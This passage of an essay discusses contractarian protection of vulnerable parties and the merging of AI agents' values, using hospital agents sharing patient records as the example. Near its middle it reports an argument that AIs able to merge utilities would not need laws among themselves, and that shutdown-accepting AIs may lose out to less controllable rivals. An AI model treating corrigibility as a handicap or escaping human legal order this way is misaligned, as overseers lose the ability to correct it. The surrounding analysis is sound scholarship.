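The proviso helps only those who take part in the bargaining. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality" (quoted in Sugden, 2019, *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*). In the eighteenth century, David Hume had imagined the extreme case of rational creatures who live among us but are too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice.

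Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, distinguishes people who cannot add to what others produce from people who cannot threaten or inconvenience anyone. A self-interested party has no reason to share with the first group or to restrain itself towards the second. Suppose a small clinic's records pass through B's system, but the clinic has nothing B wants and cannot cause trouble. Its agent will take no part in choosing the rule c, although c governs what happens to its patients' records.

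Gauthier told readers who found such results intuitively unacceptable to trust the theory, but most critics think the results discredit it. Rawls helps these critics less than one might expect, because he too set aside people whose permanent disabilities prevent them from cooperating in the usual sense, at least "for the time being".

### Can self-interest protect them?

Gauthier's is one of several theories of "justice as mutual advantage", which hold that the rules of justice are those that everyone gains from following. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, separates three objections that critics tend to conflate: that such a theory cannot protect the vulnerable, that it might protect them but does not guarantee it, and that it probably won't protect them.

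A single example is enough to answer the charge of impossibility, and Vanderschraaf (2011) gave one in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*. He argued that the critics assume a "Contribution Requirement", under which only those who contribute to the gains from cooperation may share in them. He dropped this requirement, so a member who cannot contribute may still receive a share. His example is a game that the members of a community play repeatedly, with new partners each time.

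In each round, a provider has a good to divide with its partner. An active partner can reject the offer, which destroys the good for both. An inactive partner can do nothing and gets whatever the provider chooses to give. Chance decides who plays which role, so today's provider may be inactive tomorrow. The members follow a rule with two parts:

- A provider offers half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one. Members become guilty by offering an innocent partner less than half.
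- An active partner accepts any offer from an innocent provider and rejects every offer from a guilty one, even a generous one.

A provider that cheats an inactive partner keeps the whole good that day, but later partners will reject its offers, and it will get nothing when it needs a share. Since every provider is sometimes inactive, they can all do better under this rule than under one that ignores inactive partners.

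Vanderschraaf also considered a provider whose partners are always inactive and who therefore gives the most. It still gains from the rule if it is inactive itself more than 29.29% of the time. One simple set of assumptions reproduces this figure. Let a share x of the good be worth √x, and let the provider spend all its time either providing or being inactive. Sharing costs it 1 − √0.5 = 0.293 in each round as provider and brings it √0.5 = 0.707 in each inactive round. If it is inactive for a fraction f of the time, it gains when

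0.707f > 0.293(1 − f), which is f > 0.293

The example shows that protection is possible, but Eriksson objects that it gives self-interested providers no reason to choose protection. If providers can tell who will always be inactive, they do even better by sharing with everyone except those people, because the same total is then split among fewer. The threat of punishment keeps the rule in the example in place, but a suitable punishment can do the same for almost any rule, including one that excludes the permanently inactive.

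Sugden reaches a similar conclusion with a different game, based on working-class mutual aid in Britain before the welfare state. In each period one worker falls sick and the others contribute to a collection. A worker who fails to make a required contribution loses good standing, and with it any claim to help, until they next contribute. The scheme remains stable even if some members fall sick like the rest but can never pay, and are always treated as in good standing, as long as there are not too many of them. Sugden denies that this is mutual advantage, since no self-interested person would make a separate pact with somebody who could never help in return. He calls it a duty of humanity and doubts that the label matters. It matters little to someone designing rules for AI agents, because a protective rule can last once it is in place, whatever the motive for introducing it.

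Van Schoelandt concedes that mutual advantage cannot guarantee protection for the vulnerable. Defenders of mutual advantage must therefore argue that such a guarantee is too much to demand of a theory of justice. That may be a fair reply in philosophy, but a platform operator can require a guarantee as a condition of entry, so it has less excuse for leaving protection to chance.

The objection that protection is improbable is an empirical claim, and Van Schoelandt treats it as a research programme on what makes inclusion more likely and what makes people vulnerable. Some vulnerability depends on a person's surroundings. In Eriksson's example, a person who cannot walk is disabled in a society full of stairs but not in one with ramps. The small clinic's agent might likewise have something to offer if B accepted its file format. But self-interested parties will pay for ramps or new file formats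 only if the extra contributions are worth more to them than the cost.

Insurance is another possible motive, since anyone may become disabled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes the philosopher Lawrence Becker's proposal for a scheme that would give decent care to anyone who needs it. But healthy people know they are healthy and won't want to pay as much as people who are already ill. AI agents may have more reason to insure, since a strong agent may soon meet a stronger one. Even so, if the choice were between a rule that gives the weaker party a bargaining weight of 0.8 and one that gives the stronger party 0.8, either hospital agent would prefer the protective rule only if it expected to be the weaker party more than half the time.

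Vanderschraaf himself worries that without the Contribution Requirement, the theory may include too much, because it might require people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some non-human creatures. Software could also make the number of claimants grow very quickly, because an owner can copy an agent that contributes nothing. Sugden's scheme stays stable only while few of its members contribute nothing.

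### Four protective rules for the hospital agents

A designer who accepts the case for protecting A still has to choose a method, and the table gives four. The figures assume that both agents get 0 without an agreement, except for the baseline reset, which starts from B's threat to push A down to −1. The last column covers the case where B can get 1 by running its own service.

| Method | c | A's utility | B's utility | Would B sign if it could get 1 alone? |
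|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining weight of 0.8 for A | 0.333 | 0.889 | 0.667 | No |
| Reset to the no-interaction baseline | 0.577 (from 0.816) | 0.667 | 1.155 | Yes |
| Floor of 0.75 on A's utility | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Indifferent |
| Equal gains | 0.414 | 0.828 | 0.828 | No |

**A larger weight.** The weighted Nash solution can favour the weak party as easily as the strong one. But defenders of the power view can at least look for the source of a weight in patience or the risk of breakdown, while a designer who wants to protect A has no comparable basis for choosing 0.8 over 0.7 or 0.9. B can also still gain from threats. With a weight of 0.8 for A, c rises from 0.333 to 0.471 if B can push A's disagreement utility down to −1. If B can push it down to −8, c rises to 1 and A's extra weight gains it nothing.

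A baseline reset, which measures gains from the no-interaction outcome, makes B's threat worthless however large it is, and so removes the reason to invest in threats. But it does not correct for strength that B would have had anyway. If B can get 1 alone, then 1 is B's no-interaction baseline, and the Nash solution measured from there is c = 0.768, which is worse for A than the original 0.577. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the corresponding point about Gauthier's proviso, that unequal talents could bring domination back even after the proviso has removed the gains from past domination.

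A floor that requires 1 − c² to be at least 0.75 limits c to at most 0.5. Because the floor compares A's outcomes only with one another, it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of units, but it does depend on where the scale starts. If the designer sets the floor three quarters of the way from A's disagreement utility to its best outcome, B's threat lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5, and c can then rise to 0.707. A designer should therefore measure the floor from the no-interaction baseline. A low floor may have no effect. For example, a floor of 0.6 permits any c up to 0.632, and the ordinary Nash solution is already below that.

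The egalitarian solution gives both parties equal gains. It treats them alike, so it needs no finding that A is vulnerable. Its weakness is that the result depends on the units B's designers choose for B's utility. The starting point matters here too. If B can get 1 on its own and the designer counts only gains above that, equal gains require c = 0.732, which leaves A with 0.464.

Of the four, the floor seems best suited to agents from different developers. The parties can set it without comparing A's utility with B's, and can write it as a limit on conduct, "c may not exceed 0.5", which an auditor can check against the record logs. Somebody still has to choose the number, and a bad choice could harm B's patients more than it helps A's.

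### The stronger agent still has to sign

If B can get 1 on its own, it will refuse c = 0.333 and c = 0.414, which give it 0.667 and 0.828, and A would then get 0. B is indifferent at c = 0.5, so A can get at most 0.75 from any voluntary agreement. If B's separate service were worth 1.4, A could get at most 0.51, so guaranteeing A a floor of 0.75 would prevent any agreement.

The protective rule also has to work when nobody knows how strong B is. Suppose B's separate service might be worth anything from 0 to 2, with every value equally likely, and a platform that cares only about A must propose a single rule. B accepts c if its service is worth no more than 2c, so the chance that it accepts is c. A's expected utility is therefore

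c × (1 − c²)

which is half the original Nash product and is largest at c = 0.577. At c = 0.333, A would get 0.889 if B accepted, but the expected value is only 0.296, against 0.385 at the Nash solution. Even someone with no concern for B would stop well short of the terms that look kindest to A.

The view that A ought to have better terms may still be right, but getting those terms sometimes requires changing B's alternatives. A health regulator could apply the limit on c to every service, including one that B ran alone. Other agents could refuse to deal with B, as the members of Vanderschraaf's community refuse offers from the guilty. If either step lowered the value of B's separate service from 1 to 0.6, B would sign even at c = 0.333. But the regulator or the boycotting agents would need power over B and a reason to use it, and bargaining between A and B cannot supply that reason.

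### Who decides which party is vulnerable

A weight of 0.8 benefits whichever party receives it, so parties will try to get it. Suppose each hospital agent can claim to be vulnerable and the platform believes every claim. If only A claims, it gets 0.889 instead of 0.667. If only B claims, it gets 1.633 instead of 1.155, and A falls to 0.333. If both claim, the weights cancel and c returns to 0.577. Each agent does better by claiming, whatever the other does. So both will claim, and A, the agent the weight was meant for, will get the same 0.667 as it would if neither claimed, minus any resources it used to make its case.

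Floors and equal gains encourage a different kind of pretence, in which A can exaggerate how much it loses from sharing records. If A reports its utility as 1 − c instead of 1 − c², a floor of 0.75 limits c to 0.25, which gives A a true utility of 0.94 and B a utility of 0.5. A limit on conduct prevents this only after the parties have agreed on it, because they will probably use A's reports to set the limit.

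A party may also stay weak on purpose. Economists call it the "Samaritan's dilemma" when expected help gives the recipient a reason to exploit the helper, so that the helper loses more than the help itself. Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, proves that the problem arises when help replaces the recipient's own effort but not when it complements that effort. A bargaining weight that A loses as soon as it builds its own service is the harmful kind of help. Masking software that benefits A only if A installs and maintains it is less likely to cause the problem.

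The obvious remedy is a certifier that doesn't rely on the parties' claims. It could check things that are hard to fake, such as whether an agent has other partners and how long its owner could operate without the joint service. The platform operator may be a poor choice if most of its income comes from the strongest agents. Capability tests can also mislead if agents hide their strength.

Honest certification also has a drawback, which follows from Eriksson's objection. Self-interested providers share with everyone partly because they cannot tell who will never reciprocate. A public register of vulnerable agents would let providers identify and avoid them. In experiments, weaker AI agents already tend to get worse deals, and a register could leave them with no deal at all. Giving the permanently weak special weight requires someone to identify them, but protection that rests on self-interest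 works best when nobody can. A designer who wants both kinds of protection would have to keep the certifier's findings from the other agents, or forbid those agents to reject a partner for being vulnerable.

The case for protection is about people, or other beings with something at stake, and an agent's bargaining strength can be a poor guide to how vulnerable they are. A is the weaker agent, but B acts for patients who are waiting for treatment, and some of them may be in greater danger than anyone whose records B passes on. Moving c from 0.577 to 0.333 protects A's bargaining position but harms those patients. A weak agent may even be acting for a rich owner who deployed a cheap model.

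### Who speaks for parties that cannot bargain

Patients have no vote on c in any of these calculations, so they depend on an agent that happens to value what they need. This is how contractarians usually try to include those who cannot negotiate. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes an argument by Andrew Cohen in which Bob agrees to a contract with Jane only if she accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. If Jane signs and then hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. A could likewise refuse any rule that gave patients no right to object to having their records shared.

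Julia Tanner objects that this protection depends on what the bargainers happen to care about. Bob may protect dogs but not pigs, or drop the condition when it becomes too burdensome. Eriksson raises the same problem about disabled children whose parents love them. The parents will die, and there may be nobody to take their place. Protection that depends on an AI proxy is at least as fragile, since the proxy's owner can quickly retrain or replace it.

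Rawls faced a version of the problem with future generations. The people who choose principles in his theory don't know who they are, but they know they all live at the same time, so they could still agree to save nothing for those who come later. To prevent this, he had to add a further constraint and change what the parties care about, treating them as heads of families or of genetic lines. A proxy therefore needs a motive to look after the absent party as well as a place in the negotiation.

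The seat itself can be made independent of A. Suppose the patients whose records are at issue get their own representative, with the same utility as A. The Nash product becomes

(1 − c²) × (1 − c²) × 2c

and c falls from 0.577 to 0.447, which gives A and the new representative 0.8 each and B 0.894. If B can get 1 alone, it will refuse. B can also ask for a representative for the patients who are waiting for treatment, and if that representative has B's utility, c goes back to 0.577. Once seats affect the outcome, the parties will compete over who gets one, just as they compete over claims of vulnerability. A fixed floor avoids this contest, because the number of people who speak for a group does not change the limit.

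Cook objects to arrangements that include people who cannot make agreements but give them a lower status. He would relax the test for membership so that anyone who can share goals with others qualifies, even if they cannot strike a rational bargain. A patient who could never negotiate over c can still take part in their own treatment, and on his account that is enough to count as an equal. The proposal is clearer about who has a claim than about what c should be, because a goal that a patient shares with a doctor does not specify a utility function.

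Those who bargain on behalf of vulnerable people can be vulnerable themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry credits Eva Kittay with the point that a contract which leaves out dependent people also tends to undercount the needs of their carers. A carer who cannot leave has little bargaining power, and the same is true of an agent whose instructions forbid it to abandon its patients. If another agent learns of this instruction, it can offer almost nothing in return, because the first agent will accept any rule that keeps the patients' service running.

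## The case for merging all values into one specification

The hospital agents remain separate whatever terms they accept. B can leave if its own service becomes more valuable, and either agent can reopen the argument when a new decision comes up. Supporters of merging would instead have the agents combine their values into one specification that governs everything both of them do. A single set of values ranks every option, so it gives one consistent policy. No separate party remains to start a later dispute, and the deal needs no outside court to enforce it because the merged agent pursues the agreed mix of goals as its own.

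In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two nations that might deploy a very powerful AI system together, and a couple who might buy one household robot. If they can't agree on a policy for a shared machine, each side will get its own, and the machines will compete. For the couple this means "domestic disputes between domestic robots". For the nations it could mean an arms race that leaves less time to make the systems safe. Critch wants to make it easier to negotiate over a shared machine, so that more parties choose to share one. He doesn't expect everyone to accept a single ethical principle.

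### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual recipe for a merged specification is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. The main argument for it is a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. Harsanyi was writing about a society and its members, but a merged agent can take the place of the society. In the compact version that Mongin (1994) gives, the assumptions are these:

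1. Each member ranks gambles by expected utility, as A and B do.
2. The merged agent also ranks gambles by expected utility.
3. If every member is indifferent between two options, the merged agent is indifferent too.

The merged agent's utility must then have the form

a × (A's utility) + b × (B's utility) + a constant

The third assumption means that the merged agent's utility depends only on the members' utilities. Under the other two, a coin toss between two options gives each member, and the merged agent, the average of its own utilities for those options. So when both members' utilities move halfway from one option to another, the merged utility must also move halfway. Only a straight-line formula does this for every pair of options and every probability.

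Nash's product shows what goes wrong otherwise. It is 0 at both c = 0 and c = 1, so a merged agent that used it as a utility would value a coin toss between them at 0. Suppose a clumsy version of the joint service gave A a utility of 0.5 and B a utility of 1 for certain. The coin toss gives A and B the same utilities on average, so both are indifferent between the two options, but the merged agent values the clumsy service at 0.5 and prefers it. If the merged agent instead multiplied the members' expected utilities, it would value the coin toss at 0.5 and each of its possible results at 0. It would then prefer the coin toss to both of its results, which no agent that maximises expected utility can do.

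*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer. The post recommends against adding a separate term for equality to such an AI's goals, on the grounds that the theorem's axioms are "extremely rudimentary" while the intuition in favour of equality is "untrustworthy".

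The economist Amartya Sen thought Harsanyi's theorem hardly relevant to utilitarianism, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount, because a number that describes someone's choices between gambles need not measure how well off that person is. Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi by starting from a utilitarian ranking of options without risk and assuming that it extends to gambles in a way that meets his conditions. Sen's objection is serious for anyone who wants to know what is best for society, but it matters less to two agents making a deal, because they want a policy that serves their preferences whether or not the total measures anyone's welfare.

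### Which weights reproduce a bargain

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi thought that they have an objective basis if one knows enough about the individuals, and otherwise rest on value judgements. Agents from different developers may know too little about one another to set the weights objectively, so they will probably have to bargain over them.

Give A a weight of 1 and B a weight of w. The merged hospital agent then maximises

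(1 − c²) + w × 2c

The slope, 2w − 2c, is zero at c = w, so in this example the rule equals the weight. If B's weight is 0.577 times A's, the merged agent chooses c = 0.577, the Nash solution. A weight of 0.414 gives equal gains, and 0.618 gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The plain sum is the case w = 1. If B's designers write its utility as c instead of 2c, doubling the weight to 1.155 keeps the rule at 0.577. The choice of units therefore does no harm as long as the parties fix them before settling the weights.

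Critch proves more generally that every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum, if the machine can choose between policies at random. (If the parties disagree about the facts, weights that stay fixed over time may no longer give an efficient policy.) On a graph of the feasible set, random choices fill in any dents in the boundary. A straight line can then touch the boundary at any efficient point without cutting through the set, and its slope gives the weights. At the Nash solution, each party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain, so B's weight relative to A's is 0.667/1.155, or 0.577.

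Merging can also carry out the terms that other views recommend. A weight of 0.816 for B gives the same result as a bargaining weight of 0.8, and a weight of 0.5 gives the same result as a floor of 0.75 for A. Merging is therefore mostly a proposal about how to carry out a deal, and it does little to settle who should get the better terms.

### One exchange rate for every decision

A shared weight also helps when the agents face several decisions. Suppose A minds the release of psychiatric notes three times as much as the release of X-rays. Let r be the share of X-rays that the agents may pass on without asking, and s the share of psychiatric notes:

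A's utility = 1 − (r² + 3s²)/4

B's utility = r + s

When r and s are equal, these are the original utilities. If the agents bargain over each kind of record separately, with (1 − r²)/4 and 3(1 − s²)/4 as A's utilities in the two negotiations, the Nash solution is 0.577 in both. The solution doesn't depend on the units of utility, so A's larger stake in the notes doesn't affect it. If sharing increases slightly from that point, A loses 0.29 for each unit that B gains on X-rays, but 0.87 for each unit that B gains on notes. Both agents would do better with more sharing of X-rays and less of notes.

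A merged agent that gives B a weight of 0.5 in every decision passes on all the X-rays and a third of the notes. A still gets 0.667, and B gets 1.333 instead of 1.155. The agents could reach the same result without merging by negotiating over both kinds of record as a package. That result is the Nash solution for the package, and the weight of 0.5 comes from it. But a package covers only the decisions that the negotiators thought of, while a merged agent can apply its weights to any decision that comes up later.

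Oesterheld makes the same argument for a much larger group, in a paper on cooperation between civilisations in distant parts of the universe. He argues that collaborators should all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities to get the full gains from trade.

### The value handshake

The case for merging as a way to enforce deals goes back at least to the mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), which starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on the permanent cost of making managers and staff act in the firm's interest.

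Two AI systems might avoid that permanent burden by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, and handing over all their information and assets to it. Each would need to check only once, during construction, that the new system will pursue the agreed goals. Dai thinks this is much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

People now call such a merger a "value handshake". The entry *value handshakes* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, quotes an example by the blogger Scott Alexander in which one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another into thumbtacks. A war would waste resources, leave the winner vulnerable to a third party and perhaps provoke the loser into destroying everything. If both AIs know that the first has a 60% chance of winning, they can replace themselves with one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks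 in a 60–40 mix, although adding their utility functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 won't always produce that mix.

Alexander prefers merging the AIs' values to a treaty that divides the universe in half. Some resources may be better for paperclips and others for thumbtacks, and a merged AI can use each for its best purpose without any trade. It can also present a united front to outsiders. He weights each party's values by its odds of winning a war, so a party with no chance of winning would get nothing.

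The hospital example shows how a merger enforces a deal. Suppose the agents agree on c = 0.577, and B's option of running a service alone then becomes worth 1.4. Under an ordinary agreement, B would leave and A would get 0. If the agents have merged, B no longer exists as a separate agent that could leave. The merged agent values the joint service at 0.667 + 0.577 × 1.155 = 1.33 and a service that benefits only B at 0.577 × 1.4 = 0.81. It therefore keeps the joint service running, and nobody has to detect or punish a breach.

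The parties still have to bargain over the weights before they merge. They also need a safe way to hand over their assets, since one could help build the new agent and then keep its own resources. Dai suggests that minds that can't merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goals, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. This process might stop when only two groups are left, because no third party would remain. Apart from that obstacle, Dai thinks any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into one. However, Dai (2008) soon added, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, that some pairs of rational agents will agree only to a merged agent that breaks the standard rules of rational choice.

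If AIs can merge, people outside the merger may lose a legal protection. The economist Robin Hanson hoped that advanced machines would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that machines able to merge their utilities would not need laws among themselves. It also argues that cautious developers may be at a disadvantage, because an AI that lets people shut it down or change it apparently can't merge with one that doesn't, and so may lose the advantages of coordination to less controllable rivals.

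### Value systems as tables

A handshake requires each agent to have a utility function that the other can read and combine with its own. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, start from simpler material, which researchers can estimate from surveys. They represent a value system as four things:

- a set of values, such as privacy and speed
- a set of possible actions
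- a table of judgements, with a number from −1 to 1 for how far doing or not doing each action promotes or demotes each value
- a table of preferences between values, with a number from 0 to 1 for each pair, where 0.5 means indifference

The judgements matter because agents can share a value and disagree about what it requires. At a funeral, one mourner may show respect by wearing black and another by wearing white. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) describes two people who both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. A method that combined only their rankings of values would miss this disagreement.

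The method assumes that everyone considers the same values and actions. It first finds the consensus judgements that lie closest to the agents' judgements, and then does the same for their preferences between values. For a single entry in a table, it minimises

(Σ wᵢ × |agent i's number − consensus|^p)^(1/p)

where wᵢ is agent i's weight. For a whole table it adds up the terms for all the entries before taking the root. The parameter p determines how much large disagreements count. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian.

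The following scores come from an example in Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*. Four friends rate the safety of a private car from 1 to 7 and give it 7, 3, 3 and 1. One of the 3s comes from a friend who thinks he drives badly. With equal weights, the formula compares possible consensus scores like this:

| Consensus score | Total distance (p = 1) | Total squared distance (p = 2) | Largest distance (p = ∞) |
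|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **6** | 20 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 7 | **19** | 3.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | **3** |

The consensus is 3 at p = 1 (the median), 3.5 at p = 2 (the mean) and 4 at p = ∞ (the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores). At p = 1 the two friends who agree get their own score, and the friend who gave a 7 is four points away. At p = ∞ everyone is within three points of the consensus, but nobody gets their own score.

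For any finite p, the method still fits Harsanyi's formula because it maximises a weighted sum of utilities, where each agent's loss is its distance from the consensus raised to the power p. At p = 1, every extra point of distance adds the same loss, while at p = 2 the fourth point adds far more than the first. Choosing between 1 and 2 therefore partly means making an assumption about how much agents mind large departures from their own judgements. At p = ∞, the method minimises only the largest loss instead of the sum.

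### The majority and the outliers

*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) tried the method on 795 residents of a Dutch municipality who had divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. Earlier researchers had used the answers to estimate how each resident ranked five values. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and the protection of nature tied for first. At p = 2, cost-effectiveness came first alone, and at p = ∞, all five values tied.

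Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduced the largest gap between a resident's ranking of a value and the consensus from three places to two, and raised the average gap by 8%. That seems a small increase to accept for including the minority. For the residents' judgements about which values were relevant to which policies, the same change halved the largest gap but raised the average gap about sevenfold, and the consensus was 0.5 in every cell of the table.

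A second test used survey data from 34 European countries. The researchers measured each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of people who called religion important. When they weighted countries by population, the consensus at p = 1 was 0.444, which favours permissiveness because large countries such as Germany and France do. At p = ∞ it was 0.580, halfway between the Czech Republic's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94. Population made no difference at p = ∞ because the weights drop out of the formula.

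A designer can therefore use the weights to give powerful parties more influence, and a high p to cancel that influence. But a high p helps whichever agent is furthest from the rest, so it would help a rich and powerful agent with extreme values as much as a weak agent with equally extreme values.

The choice of p also needs testing on the data. Lera-Leri and colleagues look for the p that puts the consensus equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian results. That value was about 3 for the Dutch residents and between 2 and 3 for the European countries. In the 2022 version of the European test, with countries weighted by population, p = 2.5 gave a consensus closer to the egalitarian result for judgements and slightly closer to the utilitarian one for preferences between values. A designer may therefore need a different p for each table.

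Abia and colleagues observed in 2025 that this was the only proposed method for aggregating value systems, and that its inventors had not studied its formal properties. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues have since proposed another, which lets a population settle on several agreements. For two agents, the choice of p makes very little difference. If A's number for some judgement is 0, B's is 1 and their weights are equal, every consensus between 0 and 1 is equally good at p = 1, and every larger p gives 0.5. The hospital agents could move the result away from the midpoint only by changing the weights, so they would still have to bargain over those.

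## Where merging values breaks down

Suppose the hospital agents have given B's utility a weight of 0.577 relative to A's and handed control to a merged agent, which releases about 58% of records without asking. Under the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem, a merged agent has to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. But the weight comes from a single bargain, and the merged agent will keep using it after the facts behind that bargain have changed.

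### When one party's stakes change

A neighbouring clinic closes, twice as many patients come to depend on the joint service, and every shared record is now worth twice as much to B. B's utility becomes 4c, so the merged agent maximises

(1 − c²) + 0.577 × 4c

The slope is 2.31 − 2c, which stays positive up to c = 1, so the merged agent shares every record. A then gets 0, no more than it would have had without the service. The Nash product, (1 − c²) × 4c, has doubled at every c, so it still peaks at c = 0.577. A weight reproduces a bargain only for the feasible set the parties bargained over. To get c = 0.577 from the new set, B's weight would have to fall to 0.289.

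Shared records now do more good, so one could argue that the merged agent is right, but A gives way here and gets nothing back. A single exchange rate helped both agents with X-rays and psychiatric notes, where A gave way on one kind of record and B on the other.

A better merger would cover both possibilities from the start. If the agents know that the clinic has an even chance of closing, they can bargain over a package with one value of c for each case. The Nash solution for the package gives B a weight of 0.365, with c = 0.365 if the clinic stays open and c = 0.730 if it closes. On average, A gets 0.667 and B gets 1.826. Using c = 0.577 in both cases would give A the same 0.667 but B only 1.732. Under the package, sharing still rises if the clinic closes, when records matter more, and in return A gets extra privacy if it stays open.

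This works only for changes that somebody foresaw. The parties could instead tell the merged agent to recalculate the Nash solution whenever the stakes change, which would protect A from surprises, but they would lose the gain from packages. They would also lose the single consistent ranking that made merging attractive, because the weights would depend on which options were available.

### Gains that trade off at a constant rate

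In the original example A minds the last few records more than the first few, so a weighted sum usually has its peak somewhere in the middle. Suppose instead that A minds every record equally and has utility 1 − c. With a weight of w for B, the merged agent maximises

(1 − c) + w × 2c

If w is below 0.5, the best c is 0 and B gets nothing. If w is above 0.5, the best c is 1 and A gets nothing. At exactly 0.5, every c is equally good. The Nash solution is c = 0.5. A merged agent with w = 0.5 might happen to choose it, but a tiny side benefit, such as slightly cheaper storage for shared records, would move the agent's choice to c = 1.

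Dai gives an example in which this would prevent a merger. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another wants 60% staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both can fail, for instance by fighting or by splitting the universe evenly. Suppose a merged AI would have an 81% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it pursued that one, or an 80% chance of reaching the staple target if it pursued that one instead. With equal weights, it would make paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it will refuse to merge.

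The parties can avoid this problem by choosing the weights at random. If the hospital agents toss a coin between w = 0.4 and w = 0.6, A expects 0.5 and B expects 1, the same as c = 0.5 would give them. The paperclip and staple AIs would toss a coin they both trust and then build an AI with the winner's goal, so each would have about a 40% chance of success. They have to toss the coin before the new AI takes over, because an AI that maximises expected utility would have no reason to toss one itself. In Critch's model, the machine likewise draws its random numbers at the outset, then chooses a policy and never reconsiders it.

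A lottery is fair only before the draw. Afterwards, one hospital agent has everything it wanted and the other has nothing, perhaps for years. If the losing agent still exists, it has a strong reason to back out.

Critch suggests another solution, altering the utilities slightly so that the trade-off is no longer constant. If the designers change A's utility to 1 − c − 0.01c², a weight of 0.505 gives c = 0.5, and A loses almost nothing from the change. But a weight of 0.50 gives c = 0 and a weight of 0.51 gives c = 1, so the parties would need to set the weight to three decimal places and trust that nothing disturbs it.

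The problem shrinks when the agents face many decisions with different rates of exchange. If half the records are worth 2.2 per unit to B and half are worth 1.8, a weight of 0.5 leads to sharing all of the first kind and none of the second. A gets 0.5 and B gets 1.1, which is slightly more than B would get from a coin toss. This does little for a party whose wishes always require others to give up more.

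### Parties that expect different things

The agents so far have agreed about the facts, but *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which they don't. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each a utility of 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

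No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice has less than a third of the total weight, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If she has between a third and two thirds, they split it, and if she has more than two thirds, she gets it all. At exactly a third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two options and could let the colour decide, but it still can't give both owners 27.

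Critch had already derived the general rule. To be efficient, a shared machine must do two things:

1. It judges how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs.
2. It multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party had given to what the machine has since observed.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5, and Alice gave a probability of 0.9 to what happened while Bob gave it 0.3. Multiplying each weight by the probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, so their new weights, as shares of the total, are 0.75 and 0.25. From then on, the machine relies more on Alice's predictions and also does more of what she wants.

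The proof treats the weights as if they were the probabilities of a hidden coin toss that has decided between two worlds. In one, Alice's beliefs are true and only her utility counts, and in the other, the same holds for Bob. The best policy for a machine that doesn't know how the coin landed is also an efficient policy for the two real people. Such a machine would update its estimate of the coin by Bayes' rule, and that update is the shift in weights. Critch remarks that to the machine this might feel like discovering which values are correct, although it has learned only about the world.

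Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule in a small grid world. One owner wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that its moves always succeed. The other wants goal 2 and believes that moves fail 20% of the time. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. It turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row, which the second owner would have given a probability of only 0.17. In a world where moves sometimes failed, the first move failed. The first owner had given that a probability of 0, so its weight fell to 0 permanently. An overconfident owner can therefore lose all its influence after one observation.

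#### Is a bet a good basis for a rule?

Suppose A thinks a bill in parliament has a 90% chance of passing and B thinks 30%, although the bill affects neither of them. They start with equal weights. If the bill passes, B's weight falls to a third of A's and c is 0.333. If it fails, B's weight rises to seven times A's and c is 1. A expects 0.8 and B expects 1.6, both better than the 0.667 and 1.155 they would get from c = 0.577.

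But no single probability would make the bet good for both, because A gains only if the bill has at least a 75% chance of passing, and B only if it has at most a 63% chance. At least one agent is agreeing because it is mistaken. Pitis (2023) makes a related objection in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*: if the merged agent knows more than the parties, settling their bets is worse for them as a group than using its better information, so designers should try to bring the parties' beliefs together first.

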